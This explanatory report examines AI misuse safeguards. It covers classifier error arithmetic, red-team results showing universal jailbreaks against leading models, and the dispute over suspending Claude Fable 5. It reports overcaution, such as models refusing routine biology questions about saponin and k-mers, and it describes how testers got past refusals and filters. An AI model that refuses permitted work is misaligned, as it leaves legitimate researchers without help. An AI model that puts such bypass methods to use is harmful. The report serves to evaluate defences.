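There is some experimental evidence that examining a model's internal computations helps tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Outside filters have no access to these computations, which *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) identifies as perhaps the filters' most important limitation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much that access helps. They built a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the numbers a model computes while writing its answer to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The probe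 requires almost no extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe alone did almost as well as a separate classifier made from a small Claude model. A weighted average of the two did substantially better than either, apparently because they make different mistakes. These results favour access to the model's internals, as Ball and colleagues would expect, but the best system also used a filter outside the model. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because a probe is a filter that engineers attach to a model, its success doesn't show that the model itself has good judgment.

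Tests of models' own judgment are less encouraging. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gives models benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, keeping the subject, level of detail and difficulty as constant as possible. In other tests, the malicious requests may be more technical than the harmless ones, so a model could score well by refusing anything technical. In the dual-use cases, models often behaved differently after small changes of wording. Rewording a question doesn't change the user's purpose, so a model that answers the question but refuses a paraphrase is not responding to that purpose.

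Outside classifiers can be just as erratic. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) compares three of them on reworded chemistry requests, some about risky compounds and some about harmless ones. One classifier, Llama Guard, blocked more of the harmless requests (34.1%) than the risky ones (26.0%). The other two let most of both groups through. But when the researchers gave the requests an academic framing, one of these two, GPT-OSS Safeguard, refused all of them, 72 about risky compounds and 36 about harmless ones.

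Better judgment would fix many of these errors, wherever engineers put it, but it would not supply missing facts. Even an experienced fraud investigator with good judgment couldn't tell which sender was the swindler if she had read only the email about the deadline.

### When misuse is rare

When misuse is rare, a filter can classify nearly every request correctly and still be wrong about nearly all the requests it flags.

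Suppose users send a model 100 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | about 100,000 |
| Let through | 10 | about 99,899,000 |

The classifier misses only ten harmful requests, but only about 1% of its flags are correct. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

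ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, f matters far more than s. A classifier that caught every harmful request would catch ten more than before, but about 99% of its flags would still be wrong. If engineers instead cut the false-positive rate to a tenth, about 9% of the flags would be correct. To make half of them correct, they would have to reduce wrong flags to about 1 in 100,000 harmless requests.

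How bad these mistakes are depends on what the company does with a flag. If a flag only sends the request to a slower and more careful check, 100,000 mistakes waste some computing time. If the company refuses every flagged request, the mistakes annoy a lot of people. Reporting all 101,000 flagged users to the police would be wrong, because only 990 of them were flagged correctly.

The filter's flags are more often correct if it covers only a narrow subject. Suppose 100,000 of the requests are about pathogens, 100 of those are harmful, and the company checks nothing else. Misuse is now 1 in 1,000 of the requests the filter handles. With the same error rates, the classifier catches 99 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 100 harmless ones, so about half its flags are correct and a small team could read them all. But the other 900 harmful requests, such as those from scammers, go through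 unchecked.

The same error rates are unrealistic here, because harmless questions about pathogens resemble harmful ones much more closely. Most of the harmless requests in the general example were about recipes and homework, which no classifier would confuse with requests about weapons. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless pathogen questions, it makes about 5,000 mistakes, and only about 2% of its flags are correct. That is a twentieth of the mistakes the general filter made, but they all affect people who work with pathogens, who have one in 20 of their harmless requests blocked.

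Anthropic's weapons classifiers are narrow filters of this kind. An earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Anthropic considered a limit on its usefulness. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested a newer version on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block any. Its probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more compute. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests. On 100 million requests, that would mean 50,000 refusals instead of 380,000.

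These figures include correct refusals, though genuine attempts to build weapons are presumably rare enough that most of the refusals are mistakes. An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most often. If 1% of requests were about biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, 5% of those requests would be refused, a hundred times the advertised rate.

### The cost to legitimate users

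In September 2026, Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance from plants, breaks open human cells. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA from a patient's sample so they can read the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. According to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post by one of his colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. Quick graded the best answers from two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5.

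One question and one judge aren't enough to show which model is best at biology, but the refusal was plainly a mistake and a strange one. The same blogger reports that Opus once declined to explain what a k-mer is (a stretch of DNA of a given length) the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

Researchers disagree about how easily developers can fix such mistakes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests models with questions they should refuse and questions they should answer. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the models that were best at refusing dangerous questions did worse at answering permitted ones. But most of the questions they wrongly refused were close to dangerous knowledge, so SecureBio considers the tradeoff "real but bounded" and expects a clearer definition of the boundary to help.

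LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports less encouraging results. LatchBio tested 16 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on research tasks instead of single questions. The models refused a significant share of routine work and also missed many concealed dangers. LatchBio blames safeguards that react to the wording of a request instead of the underlying biology. The k-mer refusal fits this explanation better than SecureBio's, since k-mer is a basic term in genetics and far from the boundary. A clearer boundary would help with the cases SecureBio found where the knowledge itself is dangerous, but a boundary based on subject matter can't separate a legitimate user from a malicious one who asks for the same thing.

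Wrong refusals can also make people less safe. Amer and colleagues point out that a withheld answer might have contained a warning, a remedy, or evidence that the policy was faulty. A method for identifying infections, like the one Quick asked about, is useful in the kind of outbreak that biosecurity filters are meant to prevent.

Some users who are refused switch to another model. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes a vaccine designed with DeepSeek after another model declined to help. It supports safeguards in principle but asks whether a refusal reduces the risk or just sends people to a different system. That depends on how good the alternative is. Refusing Quick's question protected nobody, since free models answered it better than Anthropic's own earlier model. If a company's model is far ahead of the alternatives, a refusal denies both attackers and honest biologists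 help they can't get elsewhere.

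## How well do safeguards hold under attack?

A refusal protects people only if it holds when someone tries to get around it. Given enough time, somebody usually finds a jailbreak, so knowing whether a safeguard can be broken is less useful than knowing what it takes to break it, who could do it, and how much they would gain.

Safes are rated in a similar way. An American safe with a TL-30 rating has withstood 30 minutes of work by testers with ordinary tools. A burglar with enough time might still open it, but a jeweller can use the rating to judge how quickly the police need to arrive.

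A safeguard can be strong against one attacker and weak against another. Suppose getting around it costs $14,000. That would stop a teenager who wants to break into his school's computers, but an extortion gang hoping for a six-figure ransom would pay it. A state laboratory could easily pay too, but it has its own virologists and so would gain less from getting around the safeguard.

### Three sets of tests

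The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summarises two years of government research on more than 30 leading AI systems. To test safeguards, the institute's staff posed as attackers and tried to extract answers that the companies' rules forbid. In every system they tested, they found a *universal jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

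The effort needed to break safeguards varied enormously. An expert needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Another model, released six months later, required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But this compares only two models, so it doesn't show how fast the whole industry is progressing. The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and safeguards on subjects other than biology were often much easier to break.

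In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, compared the main models of four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided known jailbreaks into 67 components, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,500 combinations, of which a program drew 1,000 at random and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

The researchers used these attacks to request help in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They had 72 forbidden requests for each field. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests and dropped the attacks that failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, then tried the attacks that passed this second round on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least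 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks.

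The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, so an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least that much, and might spend much more and still find nothing. A thousand failures don't prove that an attack can never work, because even if 3 in every 1,000 random attacks were universal, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 tries.

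FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it describes $58 as enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field. The technical report counts attacks even if they were universal in only one field, and none of the expert's 500 attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal for biology. The expert had found ten such attacks on the previous version, Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI seems to have improved its protection in biology. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

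In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's investigative agency, covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each platform produced usable attack information in less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

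None of the information was new, but GAO says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved seems to be an estimate, since the investigators tested what the platforms would produce and did not time people working without AI.

All four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, expand their safeguards and use several layers of security. They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO still concluded that the technology can be dangerous "in its current state". The companies may well have improved their models and safeguards, but only a new test could show whether their platforms would now refuse to help with the same plans. GAO tested each platform once and did not disclose which one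 produced which plan, so its results can't be used to rank the companies.

### Why the results can all be true

The British institute broke every system, GAO got help from four platforms, and FAR.AI couldn't break two of the leading models. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the three groups tested different things.

| | UK AI Security Institute | Timm and colleagues | GAO |
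|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading systems released up to October 2025 | Main models of four companies, July 2026 | Four most used platforms, spring 2026 |
| Subject | Several, with the most detail on biological misuse | Four kinds of weapon, and hacking | A bomb attack and an attack on the grid |
| Attacker | Experts who could invent new attacks | A fixed set of 1,500 attacks | Investigators using common techniques |
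| Success | A universal jailbreak with accurate answers | One attack that works on 75% of requests in a field | Enough information for one attack |

The dates matter because companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), so neither of the earlier tests could have used the public version. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had to restrict in June because of government concerns about its hacking abilities, is also newer than the systems in the British report.

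The attackers also differed in how freely they could adapt. FAR.AI's attacks followed a script, whereas a person can respond to a refusal by trying something else. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because they take a lot of resources to run, and acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their results for Claude and GPT therefore show that those models resist scripted attacks that can be run in bulk with few resources, but not that they would withstand a day of attacks by one of the institute's experts.

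Companies have also worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and hacking. GAO chose other subjects. A plan to attack the grid, for example, probably consists mostly of facts that people also request for ordinary reasons. These requests are hard to filter for the same reason as the marketing agency's email.

The tests differ most in what they count as success. An attack that worked on 50 of FAR.AI's 72 requests would not count as universal, but it could be very useful to a criminal who needs only a few answers. GAO needed only one plan from each platform, so a model could pass FAR.AI's test and fail GAO's.

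### What the attacker gains

An attacker gains from breaking a safeguard only if the model can then help them. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that models in 2025 gave novices modest help, even with the safety classifiers turned off.

The gain was larger for written plans. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who used only the internet. So in 2025, a jailbreak could probably help a novice write a much better plan but get only slightly better results in the laboratory.

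FAR.AI's researchers checked whether the answers they obtained were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which would give some protection. But Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so companies can't rely on it.

The gain also increases as models improve, so a safeguard can become inadequate without getting weaker. If a jailbreak costs $300 both this year and next, but next year's model can help a novice avoid mistakes that this year's model would miss, the same $300 buys more dangerous help. The British institute found that more capable models were hardly better at resisting attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance, and the institute thinks that the companies' effort and spending explain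 most of the rest. Companies therefore have to keep investing in safeguards as their models improve.

### When several layers help

Timm and colleagues recommend defence in depth, and compare it to designing an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. Some arithmetic shows why this can work so well. Suppose a company uses trained refusals, a classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers, and each stops 90% of attempts. If the layers are independent, getting past one makes it no easier to get past the others. The share of attempts that gets through all three is then

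0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. A single layer would let through 100 in 1,000.

The result is very different if the layers have a weakness in common. Let c be the share of attempts that exploit this weakness and get past everything, and let q be the chance that any other attempt gets past a particular layer. The share that gets through all three layers is

c + (1 − c)q³

Suppose c is 5%. For each layer to still stop 90% of attempts overall, q must be about 5.3%. The formula then gives about 0.05, so about 50 attempts in 1,000 get through all the layers, 50 times as many as with independent layers. Nearly all of them exploit the common weakness, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

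A company that tested each layer separately would get the same result in both cases, since each layer would stop 90% of attempts. It has to attack the whole system to find a weakness the layers share. Aircraft designers face a similar problem, because contaminated fuel can stop every engine.

Layers of safeguards are more likely to fail together if engineers build them from the same model or train them on the same examples. But layers can complement each other, as Anthropic's probe and separate classifier did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, accounting for how well the safeguards work together. These estimates are more useful than multiplying the layers' separate failure rates, because multiplying assumes that the layers fail independently, which a company needs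 to prove.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not low if an attacker can keep trying. After 1,000 independent attempts, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company providing the AI closed the attacker's account after 20 attempts, and the attacker couldn't open another, the chance would be only about 2%. Noticing failed attacks is therefore important, because it lets the company stop an attacker before one succeeds.

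Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that a single attempt to break a model's safeguards will succeed. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and at 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have about an even chance of success after 12 attempts on Gemini or 50 on GPT. A program could make either number of attempts quickly, though 50 would give OpenAI more opportunities to notice.

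Attempts stop being independent once someone finds a universal jailbreak, because the same attack will then work on most further requests. The finder can also share or sell it to people who could never have found it themselves. Seven hours of expert work is a lot for one attacker, but it comes to about 25 seconds each if a thousand attackers share the result. They can keep using the jailbreak until the company discovers and blocks it.

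### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by Isabella Duan and colleagues, identifies five main practices: filtering the training data, training the finished model to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling access, and testing it before release. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

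*Safety training* works well against people who simply ask. When FAR.AI's researchers sent their chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak, every model, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused nearly all of them. So models that look equally safe in ordinary use can differ greatly under attack, and a company can't rely on safety training alone against anyone who tries to get around it.

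The best evidence that a safeguard makes determined attacks harder is for *monitoring*, which includes the classifiers that check requests and answers. The UK AI Security Institute found the most progress after several companies added layers of protection, including real-time monitoring. Both companies whose models withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's tests had also spent more than a year improving layered defences. But companies usually introduced monitoring along with better safety training and faster repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

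Early evidence for *filtering the training data* is promising. The British institute cites signs that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective this would be in practice.

The three sets of tests provide little evidence about *access control*, because all the testers had access to the models. *Testing before release* helps stop attackers only if the company fixes the weaknesses that testers find or delays the model until it can. The institute's work with developers includes finding and fixing such weaknesses.

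Most of this evidence comes from tests rather than actual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence is limited on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Tests can measure how long an expert takes to break a safeguard, but not how many people give up after a refusal. Companies could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how often users keep trying after a refusal and how often they eventually succeed.

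### When a weaker model is available

An attacker who can't break one company's model can try another's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that everyone's security depends greatly on the least secure leading model an attacker can reach. FAR.AI's own researchers, for example, broke the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and used it to help write hundreds of dangerous requests. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because companies' closed models often refused.

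How much one company's safeguards achieve depends on how persistent attackers are. In a simple example, two of four equally capable models always resist attacks and two always give way. If each attacker picks a model at random and gives up after a refusal, the two strong models stop half of all attackers, and strengthening a third would raise this to three quarters. But if every attacker tries all four, the strong models stop nobody, and strengthening a third makes no difference unless the fourth is strengthened too.

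Real attackers include both kinds, so a strong safeguard has some value even when others are weak. A persistent attacker also has to make more attempts, which gives companies more chances to notice him. But one company may see only one refused request and not know that the same person has tried three competitors. Companies would be more likely to catch him if they shared information about such attempts.

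Models also differ in capability. If the safeguards on the strongest models hold and those on a weaker model fail, the attacker gets only the weaker model's help, as happened to the bird flu researcher.

The stronger models' safeguards have this benefit only until a poorly protected model is just as capable. The UK AI Security Institute points out that building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, which makes it harder to ensure that every such model has good safeguards. It cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can therefore delay widespread misuse of a new ability, but probably can't prevent it permanently. A delay of several months is valuable if people use it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before criminals can find them.

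FAR.AI wants to improve the least protected models by setting a minimum standard that requires models to resist well-known types of jailbreak. It argues that developers can meet this standard because other companies already use the necessary defences. Governments could make the standard a condition of buying a company's AI. This seems a sensible way to deal with the cheapest attacks, since a model that costs $58 to break makes its competitors' spending on protection less effective.

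However, Timm and colleagues score only how models respond to harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect result. A company could therefore meet the standard by turning away biologists and security staff, who might then move to a less protected model. A fair comparison would also measure how often each model refuses legitimate work.

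## How much protection is enough? The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a government that required perfect safeguards could not approve any of those systems. Developers and governments therefore have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. In June 2026, a disagreement over this between Anthropic and the US government took Anthropic's most capable public model offline for more than two weeks.

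### Residual and marginal risk

Safety engineers distinguish a system's *inherent risk*, before anyone adds safeguards, from its *residual risk*, which remains afterwards. In mature industries, regulators often compare the residual risk with a fixed limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

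Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model that precisely. Many developers rely instead on *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with a new model and some baseline. In 2024, Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay about phishing emails, brought this idea into the debate about open-weight models with Bommasani and others. Ziosi and colleagues credit them with an initial framework for assessing how much risk such models add beyond that from closed models and non-AI sources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning: an open model that offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds little risk.

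The question then becomes how much more dangerous a model would make the world, rather than whether it is safe. The answer depends on the baseline. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious network intrusions a year without any AI, and 150 with the models already on the market. Suppose also that a new model would raise the number to 200 without safeguards, but only to 155 with them.

| Measure | Calculation | Intrusions a year |
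|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Total with the new model and its safeguards | 155 |
| Marginal risk, compared with models already on the market | 155 − 150 | 5 |
| Marginal risk, compared with a world without AI | 155 − 100 | 55 |

The company could truthfully say that its model adds 5 intrusions or that AI, including its model, adds 55. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the world without language models as its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use several other baselines, including human performance, their previous models and their competitors' models. Two companies can therefore both report a small marginal risk but measure it against different baselines.

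Percentages can mislead too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates, such as cyberattacks, but with developers stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations that could use it for defence, because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release generally. On June 9 it released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 again went to a small group of trusted organisations, while Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic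 said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reported this to Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

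On June 12, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes, and did not explain the threat. That evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

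Two weeks of negotiation followed. On June 26, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

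### Two readings of the same finding

Anthropic argued from marginal risk in its defence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any provider at present. Anthropic had therefore tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch attackers through monitoring. It considered Amazon's jailbreak narrow because the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

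Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and it had good reason to present the finding as minor. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She said the researchers had asked for help that defenders need and that this was not a jailbreak, as Ma (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

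The government gave several reasons for its order. In his letter, Lutnick expressed concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models (Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass to a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as similar threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos.

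Anthropic was judging what the jailbreak had produced, while the government was worried about what else it might make possible. Anthropic's comparison only partly addresses that worry, because it shows that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report but doesn't directly show whether the same technique could have made Fable 5 find harder ones.

Anthropic responds that a narrow jailbreak can get past some of its safeguards without reaching the dangerous abilities behind them. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*, and it says Amazon's jailbreak got only into this margin. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Outsiders can't easily check this because officials had reportedly told CAISI shortly before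 the dispute to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

The same newsletter makes the best case for intervening. Anthropic had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous for the public, so if those safeguards were easy to break, Fable 5 would be too dangerous as well. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence now suggests that the safeguards were not easy to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports, for example, that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 costing less than an estimated $14,000. However, FAR.AI ran its tests in July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, and that price would not deter the intelligence agencies Lutnick named.

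The government could reasonably have asked for a short pause on June 12, when nobody outside Anthropic could be sure how far the technique reached. The actual order is harder to defend, because one aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence did not have to cut off allied governments or Anthropic's own engineers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The administration had not published an evaluation that would let anyone test Anthropic's claims.

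Officials also reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic replied that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, no company could release a new frontier model. That overstates the problem, because officials were concerned only with models at the level of Mythos or above, but for those models the demand would amount to a ban. The government eventually accepted some residual risk too, allowing Fable 5 to return even though Anthropic openly expected people to find more jailbreaks.

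Programmers bore most of the burden of the settlement. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's account is right, the classifier interrupts more legitimate work without taking much capability away from attackers.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

Anthropic's argument may have been sound in this case but may still be dangerous as a general rule. If companies are allowed to release any model that is only slightly riskier than those already available, each release raises the baseline for the next. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

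Suppose each release may add 5% to the existing risk. After n releases, the risk is

starting risk × 1.05ⁿ

which doubles after about 15 releases. If four companies each released a model every three months, this would take less than a year, and none of them would have broken the rule. Real risk need not grow this steadily, since some models add nothing and defences improve. But a company that compares its model only with the latest competitor wouldn't notice if it did. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exactly this kind of exponential growth.

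Companies' expectations about each other can make the problem worse. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each may reason that its own will add almost no risk because the other's will be available anyway. Both then release, and together they add a great deal of risk for which neither considers itself responsible. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the same concern, that companies may behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

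When an open-weight model raises the baseline, the increase is permanent because its maker can't withdraw the model as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Users can also train away the model's protections, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release is not enough to determine how much harm the model could cause later.

Some developers' rules allow them to relax safeguards in response to competitors' releases. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions help, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

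Anthropic applies a similar rule to requests to find vulnerabilities. In a July post about Fable 5's safeguards, it says it wants to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix it too, so the limit moves as competitors' models improve.

This rule makes sense for software, because an owner who learns about a flaw can repair it, and blocking defenders when attackers have other tools would do more harm than good. It would be a poor rule for pathogens, because nobody can repair the human immune system when a competitor's model starts giving useful advice on making a virus more contagious. A second model that gives the same advice also gives attackers another chance if the first model's safeguards or mistakes stop them.

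Developers have also loosened their rules in ways that don't depend on competitors. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to these frameworks, describes a developer that once promised not to release a model if testing showed a high risk of contributing to a catastrophe. Its later framework allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate-risk model. The developer disclosed this change from a limit on inherent risk to a limit on residual risk. The new limit is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it relies on the developer testing them well. The same study quotes a version of xAI's framework that requires the company to judge both each systemic risk and the overall risk. This is closer to a limit on total risk, though its value depends on how much risk xAI accepts.

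Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the world before language models, would show how much the total has grown, but a company couldn't use it to judge whether withholding one more model would help. If five similar models are already available, withdrawing a sixth may achieve little even when the total risk is far too high. A company can therefore use current tools as the baseline when deciding whether to answer a particular kind of request, but governments should measure the total from a fixed point, because only they can make all the companies stop at once.

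### Rating jailbreaks by severity

The dispute escalated partly because Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
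| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Only a trusted researcher knows it | Anyone can find it online |

The sum gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the score understates the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

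Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the assessors stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

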